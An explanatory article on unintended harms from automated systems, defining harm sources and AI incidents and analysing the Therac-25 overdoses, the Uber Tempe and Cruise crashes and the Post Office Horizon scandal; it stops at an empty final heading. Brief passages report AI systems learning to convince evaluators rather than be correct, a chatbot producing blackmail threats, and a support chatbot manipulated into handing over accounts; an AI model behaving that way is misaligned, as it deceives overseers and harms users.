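# Unintended harms from deployed automated systems and how they are assessed

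## What counts as an unintended harm

Automated systems sometimes injure people, cost them money or put them at an unfair disadvantage, even though nobody intended it. Accident investigators, courts, statisticians and software testers examine these unintended harms using different methods, and they often disagree about what to count. Three invented cases illustrate most kinds of unintended harm.

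A wheeled robot carrying shelving around a warehouse turns into an aisle where a worker is kneeling to pick up a box, and it breaks her leg. An employer ranks job applicants with a program trained on the files of its longest-serving staff. The program marks down career gaps, so women who took time out to raise children rank low. An electricity company uses a program to search its billing records for meter tampering. A customer's consumption falls while he spends two months in hospital, and he gets a letter accusing him of theft and a penalty on his next bill.

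The robot and both programs are automated systems, meaning software or machines that make or carry out decisions with little or no human action at each step. Such systems need not use machine learning; the tampering program may be just a rule that flags any fall in consumption of more than 60%. The developer builds the system, and the deployer puts it to use on or among people. The robot's manufacturer is a developer, and the warehouse company is a deployer. An electricity company that wrote its own program is both. Developers and deployers usually know different things. For example, the manufacturer knows how the robot's sensors work, while the warehouse company knows where its staff walk.

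Harm includes more than physical injury. A customer can lose money and sleep, and an applicant can lose a chance at a job without ever learning why. Judging how serious these harms are also requires knowing the exposure, which is the amount of use in which harm could have occurred, such as hours that robots work among people, applicants ranked or accounts checked. If robots break four legs in ten million hours at one warehouse and one leg in one million hours at another, the second warehouse has the higher incident rate, at 1 per million hours against 0.4. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) makes this argument against a school of researchers who judged an organisation reliable if it could have had a catastrophe tens of thousands of times and did not. Almost any organisation that is still operating passes that test. Aircraft carriers,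 which these researchers often used as an example, have a relatively high accident rate for landings.

### Misuse

Unintended harm is harm that no developer, deployer or user was trying to cause, even if they could have foreseen it. Misuse is harm that someone uses the system to cause on purpose, as when a fraudster clones a voice to empty a bank account. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, also sorts risks by which actor, if any, has bad intent. In its example of harm without an adversary, an AI agent (a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal) runs a power grid. The agent has no information that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads it and causes a power cut. Shah and colleagues call this a mistake, and say that their groups overlap and do not cover everything.

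Deliberate misuse and unintended harm can overlap. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), written for editors of a public archive of reports about harm from AI, describes an attacker who manipulates a customer-support chatbot into handing over control of an account. This is misuse because the attacker meant harm. But a company also gave the chatbot the power to hand over accounts, so anyone looking for careless design would want the case on file too.

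### Four sources of unintended harm

A system malfunctions when it departs from its own specification. For example, a warehouse robot is supposed to stop half a metre from any obstacle, but a loose cable disables its distance sensor and it keeps driving.

When a specification is bad, the system does exactly what its makers wrote down and someone still gets hurt. Suppose the sensor works, but the engineers mounted it at a height that suits standing people, so its beam passes over anyone kneeling. Repairs won't help, because nothing has broken. Dulac and colleagues stress that accidents can come from unsafe interactions between working components, as well as from parts that fail. Often the flaw is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. The employer used length of service as a proxy for being a good worker, and the electricity company used falls in consumption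 as a proxy for theft. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which human evaluators' approval was the proxy for correctness. Feedback on their answers made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct ones.

Use outside the intended setting is a different problem. The manufacturer designed the robot for an area without people, but the warehouse company ran short of space and opened that area to staff. When a system learns from examples, the limits of its intended setting are hard to identify because nobody writes down everything the examples had in common. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes researchers who trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

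The last source is failed cooperation between person and machine. Suppose a clerk at the electricity company approves every tampering letter. She sees 400 a day, the program is nearly always right, and she has stopped opening the files. Researchers call this over-reliance on a machine's output automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, in which people who labelled data with AI help were less likely to correct its errors when correcting took extra effort, or when they thought well of AI. The experiment does not measure how many wrongful letters the clerk lets through, but it gives a reason to doubt that human approval catches most of them. Skills can also fade. In one clinical study, doctors' ability to detect tumours unaided was about 6% lower after several months of working with AI.

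These sources can rarely be separated cleanly. The loose cable is a malfunction, yet a better specification would have told the robot to stop whenever its sensor stopped sending data, and in hindsight almost any accident can be attributed to a missing requirement. Johnson and Holloway, researchers at the University of Glasgow and NASA, caution that failures in software requirements are often hard to tell from problems elsewhere in development, and that investigators can go wrong by assuming the requirements were to blame. A single broken leg may have all four sources. Naming them is still useful because they need different fixes. Replacing the cable doesn't correct a sensor mounted at the wrong height, and neither repair helps a clerk with 400 files.

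A system is misaligned when it pursues aims or follows rules that differ from what its developers or users intended. Misalignment is catastrophic when the system is capable enough to cause mass death or a permanent loss of human control.

Under that broad definition, the hiring program is misaligned, and so was an early chatbot described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that produced blackmail threats no one had intended. Shah and colleagues use the word only for systems that knowingly cause harm against the developer's intent, although they interpret "knowingly" very broadly. Under their definition, the power-grid agent is not misaligned.

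### Hard cases

A harm can be foreseen and still be unintended. For example, a warehouse company might be able to run its robots at two speeds. Its engineers estimate that the higher speed will cause one more broken leg a year, and the managers choose it because orders go out faster. The extra injury is unintended because the managers gain nothing from it, and their plan would work just as well in a year without injuries. The lack of intent does not excuse anyone. As Dulac and colleagues point out, most organisations have goals other than safety, and how much risk to accept for those goals is a moral and political question that engineers can inform but not settle.

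The electricity company would be a harder case if it learned that a tenth of its letters go to honest customers and kept the program because those customers pay too. The plan would then depend on the harm, since part of the profit would come from wrongful penalties. This would be misuse, or very close to it, even though the program and the letters had not changed. An outsider could hardly tell this company from one that had never checked, and only internal documents would be likely to show the difference.

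A system can also cause unintended harm by doing what its user wants. Suppose a man asks a chatbot for a diet that will take off ten kilos in a month, follows the answer and collapses. The harm is unintended because he was not trying to hurt himself. The source is probably a bad specification, which treats satisfying the user's request as a proxy for the user's good. It could also be called failed cooperation, since he never mentioned his heart condition and nothing in the exchange prompted him to. The definitions fit less well when a user in crisis asks for help to injure himself. Strictly speaking, this is misuse, because the user intends the harm. But that label was made for fraudsters and fits him badly, and it draws attention away from whether the developer should have expected such users and built the chatbot to respond differently.

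### Two definitions of an AI incident

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that published collections of cases mostly use two definitions. One comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Its paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. Psychological harm counts as harm to health, and financial loss as harm to property. An event that could plausibly have led to such harm, such as a near miss, is an AI hazard instead.

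The AI Incident Database defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. The harm need only be alleged, because the editors do not rule on whether every claim is true. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to decide whether a system is implicated by asking if the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. They count an event as a near harm only if the system helped set off a chain of events that could readily have ended in harm, and something independent of the system stopped it.

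Their example is a robot that behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power. If the same thing happened in the warehouse aisle, the number of harms counted would depend on how harm is defined.

| What happens in the aisle | OECD definition | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|
| The robot breaks the worker's leg | Incident | Incident |
| A colleague cuts the power just in time | Hazard | Incident (near harm) |
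| The robot detects its own fault and stops | Probably a hazard | Usually not an incident |

When the colleague cuts the power, the year's total is one incident if the definition includes near misses and zero if it doesn't. The choice of definition can also change real totals substantially. In an early round of classification at the AI Incident Database, 41 entries involved actual harm, 15 were near misses, and 44, the largest group, were unclear. Adding the near misses to the confirmed harms raises the count by more than a third.

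Both definitions include misuse. The OECD's covers "intentional or unintentional misuse", where the unintentional kind is careless or mistaken use, and the database includes malicious cases as well as accidents. A count of unintended harms therefore has to exclude malicious cases such as fraud.

Both definitions also leave out some harms. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, an AI system infers from its input how to generate outputs, so a billing program that applies one fixed rule may not qualify, however many customers it wrongs. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) call the database's definition "eventy" and describe a backlog of submissions that failed to meet it, which they call issues. Under the current guide, a study that finds a pattern across many decisions, without identifiable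 cases, is an issue. A single broken leg therefore qualifies as an incident, but a hiring program that marks down thousands of women may never qualify unless one of them comes forward.

If an electricity company wrongly accuses 3,000 customers, it is unclear whether that is one incident or 3,000. Sidhu and colleagues list this among the field's open problems, along with whether unrealised harm should count at all. Legal reporting rules also differ on whether to count unrealised harm.

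### Harm compared with what

Every count of harms depends on a comparison. *Harm* (Hanna, 2015) defends the standard philosophical account, on which an event harms someone overall if it makes things go worse for that person than they otherwise would have gone. Nobody can observe how things would otherwise have gone, and assessors often cannot infer it from outcome statistics.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, show why with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a recovery rate of 80%, because half of the patients whom treatment 1 fails to help recover anyway. Now write $Y_0 = 1$ if a patient would survive untreated and $Y_a = 0$ if the patient dies under treatment $a$. For patients who care only about survival, the expected harm is the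 probability that both hold:

$$P(Y_0 = 1,\ Y_a = 0)$$

Out of 100 patients, treatment 1 saves 30 who would have died. Treatment 2 saves 40 but kills 10 who would have lived, so its rate of harm is 0.1, while the rate for treatment 1 is zero. Recovery rates measure only the net gain, which is 30 lives for both treatments. Injury rates for driverless cars have the same limit, because a fleet that lowers total injuries may still injure people whom a human driver would not have hit.

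"Untreated" is a choice of baseline, and Richens and colleagues make the choice explicit by naming a default action, which might be a placebo for a drug or standard clinical practice for a charge of medical negligence. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object that a doctor may follow standard practice exactly and still harm a patient who has a rare allergic reaction. If the default is what the doctor did anyway, comparing the two shows no harm. Beckers and colleagues instead use a default level of well-being. An act harms a person if it leaves her below that level and if the act, rather than some alternative, caused her outcome rather than a better one. They acknowledge that people will disagree about the right level, and they give no method for finding it.

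Their definition also addresses an old problem, which arises when something else would have caused the same injury anyway. If a falling pallet would have broken the worker's leg a second after the robot did, then on the simple account the robot did not harm her, because it left her no worse off than she would have been. Beckers and colleagues hold fixed the fact that the pallet did not break her leg, and then ask what difference the robot made.

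The definition cannot settle disputes about which alternatives were available. In the paper's main example, a self-driving car on a motorway detects a stationary car eight seconds ahead. The system is designed to give the driver, Bob, ten seconds to take over, so it does not alert him. The car steers into the safety fence and Bob is injured. The manufacturer argues that this was justified because hitting the stationary car would have been much worse. Bob adds a third option, saying that he would have swerved round the obstacle unhurt if the car had warned him. A hospital and a bereaved family can reach the same impasse over a tumour missed by an automated scan reader that is more accurate than humans overall, if a human would probably have caught that tumour. The family compares the death with the likely result of a human reading that scan, while the hospital compares it only with what could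 have happened under the best available policy.

Whether the hiring program harms women depends on what it is compared with. Suppose the employer's recruiters used to shortlist 30% of men and 15% of equally qualified women, and the program shortlists 30% and 20%. Women are better off against the human benchmark, which is the rate of the same harm when people do the task under similar conditions. Against a standard of equal treatment, they are still a third less likely to get an interview than equally qualified men. The employer will cite the first comparison and a rejected applicant will cite the second, both using correct figures.

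## Investigations of injuries and deaths

An accident investigation starts from a single injury and works backwards. If a warehouse robot broke a worker's leg, investigators would first secure the evidence, for example by copying the robot's sensor and motor logs before anyone restarted it. They would then put every event on a single timeline, from when the sensor first detected the worker to when the motors stopped. From this timeline they would list the conditions that contributed, including older ones such as a decision months earlier to let staff into the robots' area. For each condition, they would ask whether changing it would have prevented the injury or made it less severe.

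Answering that last question requires separate evidence, such as a simulation, a re-enactment, or a similar machine that lacked the condition. Several changes usually pass the test, so choosing one as "the" cause is partly a matter of convention. The result also depends on who investigates and what evidence they can get. Two academics reconstructed the first of the three cases below from public documents, a government agency investigated the second, and the company involved paid for the main inquiries into the third.

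### The Therac-25 overdoses

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with electrons or X-rays, gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. No official body ever investigated the accidents (Leveson, *Medical Devices*). *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) is the standard account, and is based on lawsuits, correspondence and regulators' files.

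The machine was dangerous because it combined X-ray and electron treatment. X-ray treatment needed an electron beam about 100 times as strong, because the beam first had to pass through a metal target and a filter that absorbed much of its energy. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each treatment. If the machine fired at X-ray strength while the turntable was in another position, the concentrated beam reached the patient at full strength.

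An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks, which physically kept the beam off when something was out of place. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software checks instead. One programmer had written the software over several years, partly from old code. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors and, without justification, put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at $10^{-11}$.

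On 21 March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when the prescription called for electrons. She moved the cursor up, changed the entry to "e" and pressed return through the remaining fields, all within eight seconds. By then one part of the software had read the "x" and begun setting the machine's magnets, which took about eight seconds. It should have kept checking for edits during that time, but a flag that controlled the check switched off after the first of several short delays, so it did not detect her correction. Another part of the software, running at the same time, read the correction and set the turntable for electrons. The screen and the turntable now matched the prescription, but the beam settings were still for X-rays. This kind of fault is called a race condition, because the outcome depends on the relative timing of processes that run at once.

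The machine fired, stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's manuals did not explain. The dose display showed 6 units out of the 202 the operator had requested. She pressed the key to proceed, as she normally did when the machine paused. The patient had felt a shock and was getting up from the table when the second beam hit his arm. The operator could not see or hear him, because the intercom was broken and nobody had plugged in the video monitor. Later simulations gave a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads, compared with the prescribed 180. The patient died five months after the accident. Three weeks after the first accident, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died in May.

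Patients and staff had been raising concerns for nine months. In June 1985 a woman in Marietta, Georgia, told the technician "You burned me", and the technician replied that this was impossible. When the hospital's physicist asked AECL's engineers whether the machine could fail to spread its beam, they also said it could not. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, that July, AECL suspected a faulty switch. It could not reproduce the fault, but it modified the machines and told hospitals that the change had made them safer by "at least five orders of magnitude". When a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed striped burns in December, the staff considered her heating pad as a cause. AECL told them it knew of no similar injuries, and the hospital's physicist later cited AECL's safety figure as a reason they had not believed the machine could be responsible.

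Fritz Hager, the physicist at Tyler, and the operator repeated her keystrokes until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will, and found that it appeared only when they typed fast. AECL's engineer had failed to reproduce it until Hager told him about the typing speed. In January 1987 a second fault injured another patient in Yakima. The software stored a warning about the turntable as a number that went up by one at each check. Because the number occupied a single byte, it returned to zero at every 256th check, and zero meant that nothing was wrong. The patient was injured because the operator happened to press a button when the number was at zero.

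The older Therac-20 provides unusually good evidence that independent protective circuits would have prevented the Tyler deaths. At the University of Chicago, where students trained on one, fuses blew whenever a new class arrived, then stopped for months. The physicist there traced the failures to students' unusual ways of editing entries, which triggered the same software error as in Tyler. The Therac-20's independent circuits kept the beam off, so the error was only a nuisance. Leveson and Turner conclude that fixing individual bugs is not the way to make a system safe, since almost any complex program can misbehave under some conditions. Regulators eventually required corrections that included a hardware interlock on the turntable and a circuit that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse.

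Coding errors are also an unusual cause of accidents. According to Leveson and Turner, most accidents involving computers come from flawed requirements, such as requirements that don't specify how the software should handle a particular situation. The next accident also resulted from flawed requirements.

### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018 a test car belonging to Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with one employee behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that looks for causes without assigning blame, investigated. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) contains a record of how the software labelled Herzberg and where it predicted she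 would go:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
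| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected the woman early. But each time the software changed its label for her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, and with it the evidence that she was walking across the road. It never labelled her a pedestrian, because it was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

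The software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact, and it then delayed braking for one second. Uber had programmed this delay for whenever the car needed to brake harder than 7 metres per second squared, or to build up braking force faster than a set limit, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay was meant to give the software time to verify the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake at its permitted maximum only if that could still prevent the collision entirely. It could not, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually 0.2 seconds before impact, and it hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

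Even with these limits, the car could probably have stopped in time if the software had recognised her earlier. A rough calculation from the recorded speed gives a stopping distance of about 42 metres, ignoring any lag in the brakes. The car was about 48 metres away when the software first classified her as a bicycle.

Without device records and in-car video, investigators would have had little beyond the operator's account. She told them that her own phone was in her purse and that she had been attending to the car's tablet. The tablet's log showed she had not touched it for 19 minutes, and her phone records showed she was streaming a television show. The video showed her looking down from 6 seconds until 1 second before impact.

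The NTSB named the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of operators as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. That ranking can be challenged because several other changes might also have saved Herzberg. The car, a Volvo, had its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off when it was driving. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road, and its braking system avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line, and the car was going slightly faster than the 43 mph for which Volvo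 had designed its pedestrian braking. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact, but engineers had revised it knowing about this crash.

### Automation complacency

The NTSB called the Tempe operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency of people who supervise a reliable machine to stop checking it. Watching the road is useful only in the rare moments when the machine fails, so each uneventful trip makes looking away seem safer. The operator had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. Earlier that evening, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road without consequence. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking towards the spot where she had put her phone.

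The underlying problem, which Lisanne Bainbridge described in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), is that engineers automate a task partly because people are unreliable at it, and then ask people to monitor the machine, which they also do badly. She cited older research in which even motivated observers could not stay alert for rare events for much more than half an hour. Complacency is closely related to automation bias but differs slightly from it. A complacent supervisor is not watching when she needs to intervene, whereas the clerk who approves every tampering letter shows automation bias because she sees the output and accepts it.

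Frequent warnings can make operators less responsive to them. One Therac-25 operator testified that she had become insensitive to malfunction messages, and a therapist at another clinic reported that the machine there had about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The operator had also been told in training that the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible.

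Operators predictably become complacent, so replacing one with another does little to remove the risk. Uber had cut its crews from two operators to one less than five months before the crash. It filmed its operators, but the NTSB found that it rarely reviewed the recordings. After the crash, the company restored the second operator and began monitoring operators' attention in real time.

### The Cruise dragging

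On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal when a human-driven Nissan hit her. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, which was majority-owned by General Motors (GM). Cruise (2024) included the two main inquiries in a filing with California's utilities regulator. The engineering firm Exponent analysed the crash, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise told regulators about it.

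Exponent found that the Nissan hit the woman 2.9 seconds before the taxi did. The taxi's software was tracking the Nissan and the woman and checking whether either would cross the taxi's path, but not whether they might collide with each other. She landed in the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before the taxi hit her, the last moment at which braking could have prevented contact. The taxi braked 0.25 seconds before contact and was moving at 18.6 mph when it hit her. Exponent estimated that a driver who saw her land would have needed 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to react and at least another 1.1 seconds to stop. A human driver would probably have hit her too, although Exponent did not calculate how much braking earlier would have reduced the force of the impact.

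The taxi stopped 1.78 seconds after contact. Its software's next action depended on where on the vehicle the impact occurred. The software had an inaccurate position for the woman and wrongly recorded a side collision, so it was programmed to pull over into the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. The taxi was already in that lane, but a map error mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not treat the position as a place to stop. The taxi moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 mph.

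A side camera had her legs in view throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them. The taxi stopped because one of its rear wheels was turning at a different speed from the others, which the software treated as a fault in the vehicle. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking. The comparison with a human driver therefore largely excuses the taxi for the collision but not for the dragging.

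Cruise's leaders knew about the dragging by the next morning, and the company told more than 100 employees before it briefed regulators. The company's deputy general counsel called the dragging the "Biggest issue candidly" in notes from a meeting to prepare for one of these briefings. Yet Cruise's representatives did not mention it when they met the mayor's office, the federal road safety agency and California's Department of Motor Vehicles that day. They planned to play a 45-second video and answer any questions it raised, but poor internet connections interrupted the playback. Meanwhile, the press team kept telling reporters that the taxi had stopped immediately after hitting the woman. The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit to run driverless cars on 24 October. The chief executive resigned, nine executives lost their jobs and the company laid off 24% of its staff, according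 to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but found no proof that anyone had set out to mislead them. That finding calls for caution because the firm did not interview the regulators and could not establish conclusively which video the Department of Motor Vehicles saw. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, notes that the firm's clients included GM as well as Cruise, and that its report leaves out GM's internal discussions entirely. Fortune (2024) reported that the company's inquiry also could not determine exactly what Cruise's remote assistants saw that evening. Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, adds that the outside reports excluded safety engineering recommendations from their scope.

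### Two theories of accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some accidents are "normal", meaning that the structure of the system makes them inevitable, even if they are rare. He attributed them to two conditions. The first is interactive complexity, where parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot quickly understand. The second is tight coupling, where one event leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. Perrow argued that in systems with both, small failures will eventually combine into a disaster. He doubted that extra safety devices would solve the problem, since each one adds new interactions, and he thought that society should give up some technologies, including nuclear power.

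Nancy Leveson developed a different model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), and described it in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). It treats safety as a problem of control, in which an accident means that the control structure failed to enforce a constraint, such as "the car must not hit a person in its path". An analyst writes down the constraints, then maps everyone and everything that should enforce them, from regulators and managers down to operators and software. At each level, the analyst checks what instructions go down, what feedback comes back up, and whether the controller has an accurate picture of what it controls.

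The Tempe crash fits much of Perrow's account. Discarding old positions, delaying the brakes and switching off Volvo's system each had a rationale, but together they left the car with no timely response to a woman walking across the road. The software recognised the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact. Volvo's brakes also illustrate Perrow's doubts about safety devices. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the car could not rank competing braking commands. The operator's inattention fits less well, because it was an ordinary failure, and Perrow distinguished accidents caused by such failures from those caused by surprising interactions.

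A STAMP analysis would show a gap in control at every level. The software's model of Herzberg's movement was wrong. The operator was supposed to be the main safeguard, but the system did not warn her when the braking delay began. Uber's managers seldom watched the video that could have shown them how operators behaved. Arizona had no process for reviewing a company's safety plans before testing began, so the state had little chance to discover these problems.

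Perrow and Leveson agree that accidents can arise from interactions between parts that are each working as designed, but they disagree about whether better design can prevent them. After the crash, Uber let Volvo's warnings and emergency braking operate while its own system was driving, which suggests that engineering could solve the incompatibility. A follower of Perrow could answer that the car now has two systems that can control the same brakes, and that nobody has yet found all the ways they might interfere with each other. One crash cannot settle the disagreement, because Perrow's claim is about a whole class of systems over many years. Leveson's model, STAMP, is weak in a different way, because a missing constraint, like a missing requirement, is easy to find in hindsight. It is still more useful to an investigator than Perrow's theory, since it gives a list of places to look. Perrow's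 theory is more relevant to deciding whether to deploy a system at all.

### Frequency and hindsight

An investigation can establish how an accident happened, sometimes to a hundredth of a second, but it shows little about how often such accidents happen. Cruise's chief executive reportedly called the dragging an extremely rare event the next day, when he and a colleague decided not to ground the fleet. It was the first pedestrian injury involving one of the company's cars in just over five million miles. If such injuries happen independently and at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about one in 200 million miles to one in 900,000. Comparisons with human drivers therefore need crash rates measured over much greater distances.

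Accident counts may be too low. Leveson and Turner cite a government study finding that the US Food and Drug Administration learned of less than 1% of deaths, serious injuries and equipment failures in hospitals. The agency apparently learned of the Therac-25 overdose in Marietta only after the deaths in Tyler. The six known overdoses are therefore a minimum, and calculating a rate would also require the number of treatments given on all eleven machines.

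Investigators also know the outcome, which makes the warning signs look clearer than they were. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this hindsight bias in 1975 by giving people accounts of obscure historical events. People who were told the outcome rated it as more likely than people who were not, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know. Uber's use of a single operator in Tempe looks more reckless now than it probably did before the crash. By then, Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and in most of the incidents the company had recorded, another driver had hit the test car.

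Investigators can guard against hindsight bias by comparing what happened with a standard that existed beforehand, as Exponent did with published reaction times. They can also look for warnings that people gave before they knew the outcome. In November 1985, four months before the first overdose in Tyler, Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL to make the Therac-25 shut down fully after a dose-rate malfunction, so that operators could no longer resume treatment by pressing a single key. AECL kept the single-key resume function but reduced the number of times an operator could use it from five to three.

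## Public inquiries and court cases

The investigators of the Tempe crash correctly believed the car's records over the operator's account. For more than a decade, British courts also believed the records of the Post Office's accounting software over what the defendants said, and convicted hundreds of innocent people because those records were wrong.

Courts and public inquiries both settle disputed facts, but for different purposes. A criminal court decides whether the prosecution has proved guilt beyond reasonable doubt. A civil court decides whether one party owes another a remedy, usually money, and the claimant normally must show only that the claim is more likely true than not. A government sets up a public inquiry after a disaster or scandal to find out what happened. In Britain such an inquiry can compel people to give evidence, but it cannot rule on anyone's criminal or civil liability.

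### The Post Office's Horizon software

Self-employed postmasters run most British post offices under contract. Between 1999 and early 2002, the state-owned Post Office installed Horizon, a system developed by the technology company Fujitsu, in all its branches. Horizon recorded each sale, payment and delivery of cash, and calculated how much money the branch should have. If the postmaster counted less, the Post Office held the postmaster liable for the difference, known as a shortfall.

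Horizon could show a shortfall when no money was missing. In 2015 a branch at Dalmellington in Scotland recorded a transfer of £8,000 in cash. The screen did not clear when the user pressed Enter, so she pressed it again, and Horizon recorded the same £8,000 four times. It then showed the branch holding £24,000 more than it did. The High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019) dates this bug's effects to 2010–2015. It lists 29 kinds of fault, five of which did not affect branch accounts. Another bug, named after the Callendar Square branch in Falkirk, could stop terminals in the same branch from sharing their records. The parties agreed that it occurred between 2000 and 2006, and the judge found that its effects lasted until 2010.

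Until 2000, a prosecutor in England and Wales who relied on a computer's records had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule on the advice of the Law Commission, an official body that reviews the law. The commission thought most computer errors were either obvious or came from mistakes in entering data. Courts then returned to an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not. A defendant who produced such evidence could force the prosecution to prove the records were reliable. But postmasters had little means of getting such evidence, because they could see only their own branch's screens, while Fujitsu held the error logs and the Post Office, which brought most of the prosecutions itself, insisted that its data was accurate.

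Lawyers for Seema Misra, who ran a Post Office branch in Surrey, asked the court to stop her case because the prosecution had not disclosed enough data from Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system. Judges refused, and a jury convicted her of theft in October 2010. That autumn, Post Office and Fujitsu staff met to discuss a Horizon bug that made branch and central accounts disagree. Their notes listed a possible effect on current court cases among the risks if the bug became widely known.

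Many defendants never contested the Horizon data. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found it very likely that prosecutors charged many people with both theft and false accounting. A competent lawyer would have told them that a theft conviction probably meant prison, while a guilty plea to false accounting probably did not. An innocent postmaster could therefore sensibly plead guilty to false accounting, and no court would then examine the shortfall.

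The first thorough test of Horizon came in a civil case brought by about 555 claimants. The two sides' experts agreed on several of the technical questions before the trial. *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* (2020), a note by the barristers' group Henderson Chambers, reports that in December 2019 the judge found Horizon had been "not remotely robust" from 2000 to 2010 and only slightly more robust after that.

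Proof that a system sometimes reports false shortfalls does not establish whether a particular shortfall was false. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal reviewed 42 convictions individually. It quashed 39 and upheld the other three because the Horizon data had not been essential to those cases. Hundreds of other cases remained, and in many of them records had been lost, or the defendant had died or did not want to go back to court. In 2024 Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute, without examining each one, and ministers accepted that this would probably clear some guilty people.

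The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry estimated that UK courts convicted about 1,000 people on Horizon evidence. Prosecutors charged another 50 to 60, and possibly more, without securing a conviction. About 10,000 people were eligible for compensation by mid-2025, some for losses of tens of pounds and others for bankruptcy or imprisonment. These figures count people who came forward or appear in court records. Sir Wyn Williams, the inquiry's chair, thought it almost impossible to say how many had suffered in total. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reported that the Department for Work and Pensions, with the Post Office's support, had prosecuted about 100 postmasters for benefit fraud, and that reviews of those cases were moving slowly.

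The inquiry asked the Post Office how many suicides families had attributed to Horizon, and the Post Office identified 13, six of them former postmasters. Ten people told the inquiry they had attempted suicide, and at least 59, including those ten, said they had contemplated it. Williams made no finding that Horizon caused the 13 deaths, because he had not seen the medical evidence and had no power to decide civil liability. He called a causal connection "a real possibility" and said there may have been other deaths that nobody had reported.

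Williams was satisfied that some senior Post Office employees knew, or at least should have known, that the original version of Horizon could produce errors. Some Fujitsu employees knew this before the Post Office installed the system. He left the detailed evidence for later volumes of his report. In June 2026, Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* gave September as the earliest possible publication date, but described even that as unlikely. The police were waiting for the report before recommending any charges.

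### Benavides v. Tesla

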